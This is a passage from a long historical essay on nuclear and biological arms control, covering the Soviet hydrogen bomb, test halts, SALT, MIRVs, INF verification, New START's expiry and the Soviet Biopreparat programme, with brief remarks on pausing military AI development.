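The archives show that Soviet work began well before the American debate. Goncharov, a Soviet weapons designer who used papers closed to foreign scholars, traces it in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996) to intelligence reports of 1945. A small team started theoretical work in June 1946. On 13 March 1948 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet agent in London a detailed account of American ideas. Three months later the Soviet government ordered a feasibility study and set up the group in which Sakharov thought of the layer cake design that autumn.

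By mid-1949 Soviet scientists had drafted plans for organised research on a hydrogen bomb, but their leaders put off deciding whether to build one. Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates* (1996), shows that the committee in charge took up the matter within four days of Truman's announcement. On 26 February 1950 the Soviet government ordered the development of a one-megaton bomb, to be ready in 1954. Some American advocates of the bomb had feared that the Soviet Union was already ahead, but it had not yet decided to build one, and Truman's decision seems to have led it to do so.

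This suggests that American restraint could have slowed the Soviet programme even if it had not persuaded Stalin of anything. It doesn't refute Sakharov, because Stalin had the scientists, the plans and every reason to want the bomb, and silence from Washington might only have postponed his order.

The stolen material was also less useful for the hydrogen bomb than it had been for the atomic bomb. Fuchs had passed on the idea of compressing fuel with radiation, but neither side understood its importance at the time. Bethe argued in 1952 that the early American plans were wrong on every important point and would have led Soviet scientists to the same failure. Goncharov's documents largely support him, since one Soviet team worked on a version of the old American design until the end of 1953 before proving that it could not work.

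They also allow a check on York's more probable case, which depends on how much the Soviet programme gained from American tests. York suspected that fallout from Mike had given useful clues. Holloway reads Goncharov's evidence as showing that Soviet designers learned nothing of interest from Mike, though news of the test led Lavrenti Beria, who ran the programme, to demand more effort on the layer cake. Bravo had more effect, because it convinced Soviet scientists that an efficient design existed and that it was neither of the two they had been developing. They worked out radiation compression in March and April 1954, within weeks of the test. Some of them had been looking for a two-stage design since 1952, so they might have found it without Mike and Bravo. It would probably have taken them longer, as York thought, but nobody can say whether by months or years.

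York believed that even a short delay might have been valuable. Stalin died in March 1953, and Eisenhower and Khrushchev were more interested in arms control than their predecessors, enough to stop testing for a time in 1958. York thought the chance that they would have agreed to do without the hydrogen bomb was much less than even, but that the possible benefit justified a small risk.

Sakharov and York disagree less than they appear to, because both of York's alternatives assume what Sakharov predicted, that the Soviet Union would go ahead regardless. The evidence suggests that the Soviet Union might not have matched American restraint, but that restraint might still have been safe. A new Soviet bomb could not have destroyed the American ability to retaliate, and the United States would have seen the test and had time to respond before the Soviet Union could build many more. A government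 that wanted to pause military AI development based on this case would need to know that its existing forces could survive whatever its rival built during the pause.

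## Limits on nuclear tests and missiles, 1958 to 2026

By 1958 the United States and the Soviet Union both had hydrogen bombs and were testing new designs as fast as they could. That autumn they stopped testing, though no treaty required it. Over the following decades they limited their tests, missile defences, missiles and warheads, but kept competing in areas the limits didn't cover. The last limits on the size of their arsenals expired in February 2026.

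### A halt without a treaty

In 1954 the American Bravo test scattered radioactive ash over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and public opposition to testing grew. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The offer was popular, and its timing suited the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of tests while the Americans were about to begin one.

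American military leaders worried about cheating. According to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, President Eisenhower called a conference of experts, who met for two months and concluded that a network of monitoring stations could police a complete ban. In August he offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October while the three countries negotiated. All three hurried to finish the tests they had planned, and carried out 116 that year, twice as many as in 1957. The Soviet Union set off its last two bombs in the first days of November.

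This was reciprocated restraint, in which one side matches the other's voluntary step without a treaty. It lasted almost three years. Talks on a permanent ban meanwhile went badly, because new data showed that small underground explosions were harder to tell from earthquakes than the experts had thought. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to give notice first. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Defense Department later pressed President Kennedy to resume testing because they thought the halt was delaying new weapons.

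The Soviet Union resumed testing first. It announced the decision on 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, and began two days later. By the end of the year it had carried out nearly 60 tests. On 30 October it exploded a 50-megaton bomb, which is still the largest ever exploded. According to ADST (2016), an archive of American diplomats' recollections, a bomber could deliver it. A test series of that size takes months to prepare, so the work must have started while Soviet diplomats were still discussing a ban in Geneva.

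The Soviet Union gained less from the breakout than the scale of its testing suggests. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September, but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. The United States had about 22,000 nuclear weapons in 1961 and the Soviet Union roughly 2,500, so an eight-month head start in atmospheric tests could not have enabled the Soviet Union to disarm it. The political damage lasted longer. After 1961 the United States refused to suspend underground tests without a formal agreement, according to ACDA (2025), an official history of the US arms control agency.

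### Osgood's small steps

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood described how a government could deliberately start a sequence of matched steps. He called the method graduated reciprocation in tension reduction, or GRIT. The government announces a conciliatory step, takes it on schedule without waiting for a promise, and invites the rival to respond in kind. The Belfer Center explains that the step should be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large and clear enough to convince the rival that something has changed. If the rival matches it, the next step can be bigger. If not, the government can reverse its own step and lose little.

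The stag hunt payoffs from the first section show why a small step can make sense when a large one does not. Suppose a government thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival will show restraint. Full restraint is then worth 2.2 on average and racing 2.4, so the government should race. A trial step with a tenth of the stakes would lower its average payoff by only 0.02. If the rival matches the step, the two can work towards mutual restraint, which is worth 4 a round to each, compared with 2 when both race. But a rival that is playing a prisoner's dilemma could match the small steps and then exploit the first large one.

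### Kennedy's pledge and the treaty of 1963

On 10 June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. "We will not be the first to resume," he said, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. The pledge fits Osgood's method. It was public and easy to reverse, and the United States gave up little by making it, because it had finished its last big atmospheric series in November 1962. American officials also kept the option of testing open. An Office of the Historian document catalogue lists decisions on overseas atmospheric tests from a meeting eight days after the speech.

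The Soviet Union turned off its radio jammers so that people could hear a recording of the speech on Voice of America. The next day it dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States then dropped its objection to restoring the full status of Hungary's UN delegation. The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance* (2014) lists these steps along with the 20 June agreement to set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, an Ohio newspaper called the speech an "appeasement cue".

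Each side could check a halt to atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, because wind carries fallout across borders. A ban on underground tests needed inspections, and the two governments could not agree on how many. Time reported that the United States first asked for 20 and later for seven. The Soviet Union offered three, withdrew the offer in 1961, and by early 1963 was again willing to consider two or three. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, Soviet leaders feared inspectors might find out how much the Soviet Union had exaggerated its number of usable weapons.

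Monitoring from a distance also produced false alarms. On 21 June 1963 Kennedy wrote to the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, about a second suspicious event near the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk. By later counts, the Soviet Union carried out no nuclear tests that year.

On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban on all but underground tests, as the United States and Britain had proposed the year before. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty that month, and the three countries signed it on 5 August. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It permits them underground if no radioactive debris leaves the testing country, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* explains.

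The table adds up yearly figures from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*. The atmospheric column includes a few underwater tests.

| Years | US, atmosphere | US, underground | Soviet, atmosphere | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1958 | 174 | 22 | 83 | 0 |
| 1959–1960 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961–1963 | 43 | 110 | 136 | 2 |
| 1964–1992 | 0 | 683 | 0 | 494 |

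The treaty ended atmospheric testing by both countries, and they moved their programmes underground. Together they averaged 30 tests a year from 1945 to 1963 and about 41 a year from 1964 to 1992. France and China did not sign, and exploded about 70 more bombs in the atmosphere, the last in 1980. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, thinks the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of nuclear weapons by making tests much more expensive. The treaty also greatly reduced fallout, as most of the protesters had wanted.

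It is hard to say how much of this Kennedy's pledge achieved. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments eight months earlier, Khrushchev was quarrelling with China, and both superpowers had just completed their largest series of atmospheric tests. The partial ban had been on offer since 1962, so the pledge probably affected the treaty's timing more than its terms. But Khrushchev told the American negotiator Averell Harriman that the speech was the best by any president since Roosevelt, so it seems to have made it easier for Khrushchev to agree.

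### Later test halts

Gorbachev tried a similar step in August 1985, when he stopped all Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration said it needed to keep testing, and carried out 14 tests in 1986 while the Soviet Union carried out none. According to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet government ended the halt in February 1987 because the United States had not stopped. The eighteen-month halt did the Soviet Union no obvious military harm, but it did not lead to a test ban.

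The Soviet Union halted testing again in October 1991, and this time the United States followed, when Congress ordered a pause a year later. Neither the United States nor Russia had tested again by October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so this restraint has lasted more than thirty years without a binding ban on underground tests. It has been easier for countries that had already tested hundreds of designs and could maintain their weapons with computers and laboratory experiments.

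### The withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, a month after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its nuclear artillery shells (about 1,300) and the warheads of its short-range ground-launched missiles (about 850). It would also take short-range nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. Bush asked the Soviet Union to do the same but did not wait for an answer.

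Gorbachev responded eight days later by promising to destroy Soviet nuclear artillery shells, nuclear mines and short-range missile warheads, and to remove short-range weapons from ships. A treaty would have taken years, and the Soviet Union broke up in less than three months. By the middle of 1992 the Russian army had moved all the short-range weapons in the other former Soviet republics to Russia.

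Nobody outside the Soviet armed forces knew how many short-range nuclear warheads the Soviet Union had. Estimates for 1991 run from about 12,000 to almost 22,000. The two presidents had agreed on no starting figure and no inspections, and a nuclear artillery shell fits easily in a truck. Russia later reported that it had nearly finished the promised cuts. An American official said in 2004 that Russia had not kept all its promises, and Russia answered that they had been voluntary. The US government now estimates that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads. Most of the Soviet warheads are clearly gone, but outsiders cannot tell how many Russia dismantled because of the promise and how many it would have retired anyway.

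The United States could accept so much uncertainty because it had little use left for its own short-range weapons. Soviet troops were leaving Eastern Europe, and shells fired from West Germany would have landed on Germans or Czechs. Bush also worried more about someone stealing a Soviet warhead than about the Soviet army keeping a few thousand too many.

### Counting silos from space

President Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first limits on the weapons themselves in Moscow on 26 May 1972, in two agreements known together as SALT I. One was the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which allowed each country 100 interceptors at each of two sites. The two countries cut this to one site each in 1974. The other agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. The United States could have 1,054 land-based launchers for long-range missiles and up to 710 launchers on submarines, while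 the Soviet Union could have 1,618 on land and up to 950 on submarines.

The limit on defences followed from an argument that the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967. McNamara argued that if one country defended its cities, the other would build more missiles to get through, leaving both poorer and no safer. American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* explains that Kosygin, who remembered the German invasion, thought leaving cities undefended would invite another disaster. McNamara also seemed hypocritical, because he had justified a limited American system to Congress. Soviet leaders changed their minds within five years, probably because they had come to expect the American system to be better than theirs.

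Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, attribute the launcher agreement to satellites. A silo is a large concrete structure that takes many months to build, and a passing satellite can photograph it. Missile submarines come from a few known shipyards. The agreements forbade each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding launchers from them. Coe and Vaynman show in their appendix that the negotiators limited launchers because American satellites could reliably detect them but not the missiles inside. Each government could then detect a significant violation long before the new silos were ready.

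### Multiple warheads

A limit on launchers does not limit how many warheads each missile carries. By the late 1960s American engineers had designed missiles that could release several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Minuteman III carried three. It was meant to overwhelm any missile defence the Soviet Union might build, according to the chapter *Preponderance Lost* in *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the official Paul Nitze. The number of warheads on a missile cannot be seen from above its silo.

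Flight tests were the one stage that outsiders could observe, by tracking the missile on radar and listening to its radio signals. A ban would therefore have been easiest to check before the tests were complete. The United States began its tests in August 1968. In the spring of 1970 it proposed to ban testing and deployment, with inspectors on the ground. This would have stopped Soviet engineers before their first test, when the Americans had nearly finished theirs. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production and deployment but allow tests, without inspectors, which would have let it catch up under a ban that nobody could check. Each government rejected the other's terms, and the first Minuteman IIIs entered service that June.

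Advocates of deploying missiles with multiple warheads had a serious argument, because the Soviet Union was building a missile defence around Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 removed most of the danger from such defences, but the United States continued to deploy multiple warheads.

The American lead in multiple warheads lasted about five years. The Soviet Union tested its own in 1973 and had them in service by 1975, on larger missiles that could carry more of them. The biggest, which NATO called the SS-18, carried up to ten, and the Soviet Union eventually had 308 of these missiles, enough to deliver 3,080 warheads. An attack with two warheads on each of the 1,054 American silos would have used 2,108, leaving 972 along with the rest of the Soviet force. If each of the 308 missiles had carried one warhead, they could have attacked only 154 silos with two warheads each.

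Multiple warheads thus gave an advantage to whichever side fired first, and by the late 1970s many Americans feared for their own silos. Soviet strategic warheads rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to around 10,000 in the mid-1980s. Henry Kissinger, who as Nixon's national security adviser had supported deployment, said in 1974: "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world." (MIRV is the abbreviation for these warheads.)

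American restraint alone might not have prevented this, because Soviet engineers were already working on the technology. But waiting would have carried little risk, because American missile submarines could survive an attack and the United States could have finished its tests quickly if the Soviet Union had started its own. As in York's estimate for the hydrogen bomb, the danger of waiting depended mainly on whether existing forces could still retaliate.

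### Why inspection is hard to agree on

Satellites let the two governments avoid the question of inspectors, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors may learn so much that their government would do better to attack, or to build more effective weapons of its own, than to keep the agreement. With some weapons, but not others, inspectors can learn enough to catch cheating without creating this danger.

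Coe and Vaynman's model shows how good monitoring must be to deter cheating. Let *a* be the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, and *c* the chance that the other side catches it in that period if it has not yet succeeded. *S* is the total benefit that the two sides get from the agreement, and *G* is what the cheat gains by having the weapon instead of being caught without it. Leaving out the programme's cost, an agreement can deter cheating if

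[*a* + *c*(1 − *a*)] × *S* ≥ *a* × *G*.

Suppose *G* is five times *S*. If a secret programme has a 10 percent chance of success in each period, the other side must catch at least 44 percent of unsuccessful attempts. If the chance is 20 percent, it must catch all of them. When *G* is only twice *S* and the chance of success is 10 percent, catching 11 percent is enough. As in the earlier calculation about slow detection, a faster or more powerful weapon requires better monitoring.

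Coe and Vaynman also find that if inspection could reveal cheating and nothing else, the two sides could always reach an agreement, however fast or decisive the weapon. Since cheating would be seen, a country that broke the agreement would do no better than one that armed openly without one, so both sides might as well save the money. But this assumes that the other side can respond as fast as it would have without the agreement. A country that has closed its laboratories or dismissed its engineers may not be able to. Britain could recover from its pre-1909 naval cuts because its shipyards had kept their capacity.

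#### The missile freeze of 1964

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed to freeze the number and characteristics of both sides' strategic missiles, bombers and missile defences. American negotiators asked for extensive inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. In June American officials still had not settled how to control launchers, how far to restrict research and test models, what counted as a missile defence, or whether spot inspections needed overflights, according to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Actions*. They eventually concluded that inspecting factories would reveal too much about American warheads and decoys, but that they could not be sure of Soviet compliance without it.

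Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference between this failure and the success of 1972 to satellites, but satellites probably explain only part of it. American satellites had been photographing the Soviet Union since 1960, and an American list of possible proposals from around 1964, kept by the Office of the Historian, already mentions that the country's own surveillance might be enough to check reductions in strategic weapons. The freeze would also have left the Soviet Union far behind, since the United States had several times as many long-range missiles. Better satellites probably made the 1972 agreement possible, but the Soviet Union also had a reason to want it by then, because it had more launchers than the United States and could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority.

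#### The missile treaty of 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty abolished all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Satellites alone could not verify the ban, because many of these missiles travelled on trucks and could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States had demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, where they might learn about stealth technology and radar. Critics in Washington called the demand the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let Soviet officers inspect the factory that made the breakfast cereal.

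The final treaty allowed inspections at listed sites and permanent monitoring at the gate of one factory in each country. The Soviet factory made the permitted SS-25 missile, whose first stage was identical to that of the banned SS-20. American engineers developed an X-ray scanner that measured the second stage inside its closed container, which was enough to tell the missiles apart without revealing the rest of the design. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors at missile bases told the two apart by detecting neutrons from their warheads.

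The Soviet leadership also changed its mind about secrecy. When the Politburo discussed inspections of the army in Europe in 1986, the chief of the general staff, Sergei Akhromeyev, objected that foreigners would see how weak and disorganised the army's divisions were. The politicians overruled him because they thought inspections would embarrass the generals without weakening the country. By June 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

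The theory explains this outcome well, but the new equipment was only part of the change. Gorbachev also wanted to cut military spending and accepted inspections that his predecessors would have refused. Vaynman has since studied such changes of leadership. According to New Books Network's summary (2026), her book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political uncertainty inside a country can make arms control with its enemies possible.

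### How the agreements ended

The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 13 June 2002, after six months' notice, because it wanted missile defences against countries such as North Korea and Iran. The next day Russia abandoned START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had not yet come into force. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons designed to get past American defences, including a gliding warhead and a nuclear-powered cruise missile, and said they were a response to the American withdrawal. Some of the projects had begun before the withdrawal, but McNamara had predicted this kind of response.

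The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, when the United States withdrew. The United States had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and inspectors could not settle the matter because the treaty's inspections had ended on schedule in 2001. American officials also disliked that the treaty did not cover China, most of whose missiles had ranges it banned. Sixteen days after withdrawing, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile. Russia said it would not deploy missiles the treaty had banned unless the United States did, but it fired one at Ukraine in November 2024 and formally dropped the promise in August 2025.

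The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research centre sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is generally reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The United States took five years to withdraw after accusing Russia, which fits that description. The delay was a failure to enforce the treaty, but it did little military harm, because Russia's missile did not give it a decisive advantage in those years and the United States had air-launched and sea-launched missiles that could reach the same targets.

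New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its inspectors could count the warheads on missiles they selected, which satellites could not do. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that the inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023, during the war in Ukraine, Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Russia said it would respect the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

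### Since New START

Putin had offered in September 2025 to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same and did not upset the balance, for instance by building up its missile defences. The offer resembled the kind of step Osgood proposed, but had more conditions. Trump at first called the idea good. IBC World News' *U.S. Calls for New Nuclear Arms Control Treaty* (2026) reports that when the treaty expired, he asked for an entirely new agreement. His under secretary of state for arms control, Thomas DiNanno, said that a treaty with only one other nuclear power no longer suited a world with several.

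China had more than 600 warheads by then, up from about 200 in 2020. It refuses to join talks because the American and Russian arsenals are still much larger. Russia wants Britain and France included as well. American officials met Russian and Chinese delegations separately in Geneva that February, according to Fakti.bg (2026), a Bulgarian news site that cites Reuters. Seven months later, no negotiations on a replacement had begun. Putin's spokesman said that even if talks started promptly, the process would be long, according to DeCamp (2026) in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

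On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks but set no date and announced no talks on limits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

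Russia said in February that it would stay within New START's limits on certain conditions, including American restraint. Each country can still check part of this by using satellites to count silos and submarines, as in 1972. Warheads are harder to check, as they were then. The United States has about 400 Minuteman IIIs in service, each with a single warhead, and could again arm some of them with three. Russia also has missiles with room for more warheads. Adding warheads would take months or years, but without inspectors the other side might have trouble telling how far the work had gone.

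## The American renunciation of biological weapons and the Soviet programme

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, which harm people, animals or crops with bacteria, viruses or poisons made by living things. He did not require the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning the weapons in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Advocates of racing most fear this kind of situation, in which one side stops and its rival only pretends to.

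### What Nixon gave up

The American programme started in 1943 at Camp Detrick in Maryland. By 1969 the army had seven agents ready for use against people, including the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia, and it also had fungi that destroy wheat and rice. In a test at a Pacific atoll in 1968, a jet sprayed a bacterial toxin, and the army calculated that one load could cover 2,400 square kilometres and disable about 30 percent of the people there. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of work had come to fruition.

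The stockpile was small and included about 100 kilograms of dried anthrax spores. In 1993 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, estimated that this amount could kill one to three million people if sprayed over Washington on a clear, calm night. For a sunny day with a light breeze, it estimated between 130,000 and 460,000 deaths.

Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for a review of the programme in April 1969, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one the next month. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the weapons so that the United States could retaliate in kind. Laird's office, the State Department and the president's science advisers favoured giving them up. So did Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger and sent him papers on the subject.

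Opponents thought biological weapons were badly suited to battle. Infected soldiers can keep fighting for days before they fall ill, and a change in the wind can carry the germs back to the attacker's troops. The weapons also added little to deterrence, because the United States could already answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

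The risk of proliferation gave the United States another reason to stop. Biological weapons are cheap, so if American scientists perfected them, poorer countries might copy their work and threaten American cities, which otherwise only nuclear powers could do.

Nixon also faced public opposition. In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* emphasises the pressure at home and abroad over tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. These were all chemicals, but critics usually attacked chemical and biological weapons together. Nixon told officials to stop using a single term for both and to treat the two programmes separately in *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (National Security Council, 1969), which recorded his decision. He could then give up the weapons that the armed forces valued least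 and keep most of the others.

Nixon extended the ban to toxins in February 1970, and the United States destroyed its stockpile over the next three years. It continued defensive research, which included studying offensive methods where necessary for defence. The CIA did not fully comply with the order. In 1975 Senate investigators learned that a CIA officer had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin.

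### A treaty without inspectors

Britain had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union at first wanted to ban chemical weapons in the same agreement, but dropped this demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents in types or quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes".

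This definition makes cheating hard to prove, because it depends on what a government intends. A vaccine factory and a weapons plant can use the same fermenters and the same bacteria. A country doesn't need a large stockpile, since it can keep small seed cultures and grow tonnes of agent in weeks. The satellites used to count missile silos in the 1970s were of little use for detecting such violations.

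The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors, and the United States did not insist on them. Nixon's government had already decided that it was better off without the weapons, so it saw any restraint by others as a bonus. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation, and Russia now holds the Soviet Union's permanent seat.

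Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that inspectors would probably miss a hidden programme while learning secrets from drug companies and defensive laboratories. This is an unusually severe form of the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe. The convention had 189 members in April 2026 but still no binding means of verification, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026).

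### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme was older than the American one. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* traces it to 1928, when Jacov Fishman, the director of the military chemical agency, recommended it after testing anthrax on animals. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading molecular biologist, helped persuade the Soviet leadership that genetic engineering could produce much better weapons. He probably also wanted money for his field, which had suffered from decades of political interference.

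In 1973 and 1974, with the convention signed but not yet in force, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical agency and did make medicines and vaccines. By most estimates it had about 40 sites and at least 30,000 employees. The Federation of American Scientists estimated that it had between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens. Military institutes and several ministries ran the rest of the programme. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* gives a total of 65,000 people across the programme, about 16 times as many as the American programme had at its wartime peak.

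Soviet scientists worked on diseases including anthrax, plague, tularemia, glanders, smallpox and Marburg virus disease. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the older American and Soviet programmes had used selection to breed more dangerous or antibiotic-resistant strains. Biopreparat added genetic engineering. It is uncertain how many of the altered strains became usable weapons, but unaltered anthrax was also dangerous. One Biopreparat plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in ten months of war.

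The eradication of smallpox made the Soviet work on the virus more threatening. The Soviet Union had proposed the worldwide campaign in 1958 and donated much of the vaccine. After the last natural cases in 1977, countries stopped vaccinating, so fewer people each year were immune to a virus that Soviet weapons scientists were still growing.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people began to die of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. American intelligence suspected a leak from a military laboratory there, but Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. The Soviet explanation was plausible because farm animals in the region did catch anthrax, and Meselson himself took it seriously in the 1980s after hearing Soviet doctors present it.

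He could investigate on site only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had hidden their notes and tissue samples. The samples, from 42 victims, showed damage typical of inhaled spores, especially in the lymph nodes of the chest, whereas eating infected meat mainly damages the gut.

The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin, who was on Meselson's team, visited victims' families to find out where each person had lived and worked. The team then mapped where the victims had been during the day on Monday 2 April. Most had been in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running south-east from the military compound to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Airport records showed that the wind had blown in that direction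 on 2 April, but not on the other days just before the first cases.

The team published its results in 1994. It identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died, and concluded that a cloud of spores from the compound had infected them. It estimated that the spores weighed between a few milligrams and almost a gram in total. The evidence on the cause is about as good as it can be for a secret accident, but the team could obtain it only with the help of Russian doctors and after the Soviet government had fallen.

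### Defectors and closed doors

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He revealed that the Soviet programme was ten times as large as American and British intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The two governments kept their complaints to Mikhail Gorbachev private, partly because they needed his help with German unification and other arms agreements.

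In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. Their hosts had cleaned the laboratories and avoided many questions, but the visitors saw chambers for testing clouds of germs and small explosions, which vaccine research would hardly need. That December Kanatjan Alibekov, Biopreparat's deputy head, visited the United States with a Soviet delegation. He found old weapons buildings empty or in civilian use and concluded that the Americans really had ended their biological weapons programme. He defected in 1992 and later shortened his name to Ken Alibek.

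*The Soviet biological weapons program* (Leitenberg and Zilinskas, 2012), a history based partly on interviews with former participants, reports that Gorbachev tried to end the programme, but the United States and Britain never got clear evidence that he had. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in April 1992 and ordered it to end. That September, Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to open non-military sites to each other's experts.

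Visits took place in 1993 and 1994. Russian inspectors also went to sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer, and those visits made the industry warier of inspections. The three governments could not agree on visits to military laboratories, and the arrangement had collapsed by about 1996. In *Nuclear blindness* (1999), Christopher Davis, a British intelligence specialist who had questioned Pasechnik, listed what remained unknown, including what had happened to the seed cultures, the production plans and thousands of staff.

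Russia has never opened those military laboratories. The US State Department (2025) assessed that Russia "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" in violation of the convention. It said Russia had absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it, and was renovating a military institute near Moscow that had once made weapons from viruses. The public version of the report contains little of the evidence. Russia makes similar accusations. On 9 April 2026 Dmitri Medvedev, deputy chairman of its Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of violating the convention through more than 300 foreign laboratories, but La Nouvelle Tribune found that he gave no documented evidence.

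A death in Siberia in October 2026 showed how little outsiders can check about Russian biological research. Darya Shipilova, a worker at a plague research institute in Irkutsk, died of what Russian officials called pneumonia of unknown origin. According to UNN's *The Russian Federation refused to disclose data to the WHO*, the World Health Organization asked Russia for details five times and received only the public statement. The defence ministry had recently paid for new equipment at the institute. But plague occurs naturally in the region, and even a laboratory infection would not prove weapons work, as Outlook India's *Why a Suspected Plague Case at Russia’s Irkutsk Anti-Plague Institute Raised Bioweapons Questions* points out.

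### Did American deception encourage the Soviet programme?

The Soviet government may not have believed that the United States had stopped. According to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that American intelligence spread false stories that persuaded Soviet leaders that the United States was still secretly making biological weapons after 1969. Soviet officials appear to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were doing the same.

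The public record of these operations is incomplete. The best-documented one concerned nerve gas, a chemical weapon. Joseph Cassidy, an American sergeant posing as a traitor, gave Soviet military intelligence more than 4,000 pages of documents, some of them misleading. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that double agents had also passed on false information about biological weapons. The likely purpose was to make the Soviet Union waste money on work that had failed in the United States or that American officials thought useless.

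Soviet officials might have distrusted Nixon even without the deception. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues thought the announcement was a trick, and Sakharov thought Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint on the hydrogen bomb the same way. The plans for Biopreparat also had powerful supporters at home. So the deception probably strengthened an existing belief, and it may have affected the size of the anthrax programme more than it affected the decision to cheat.

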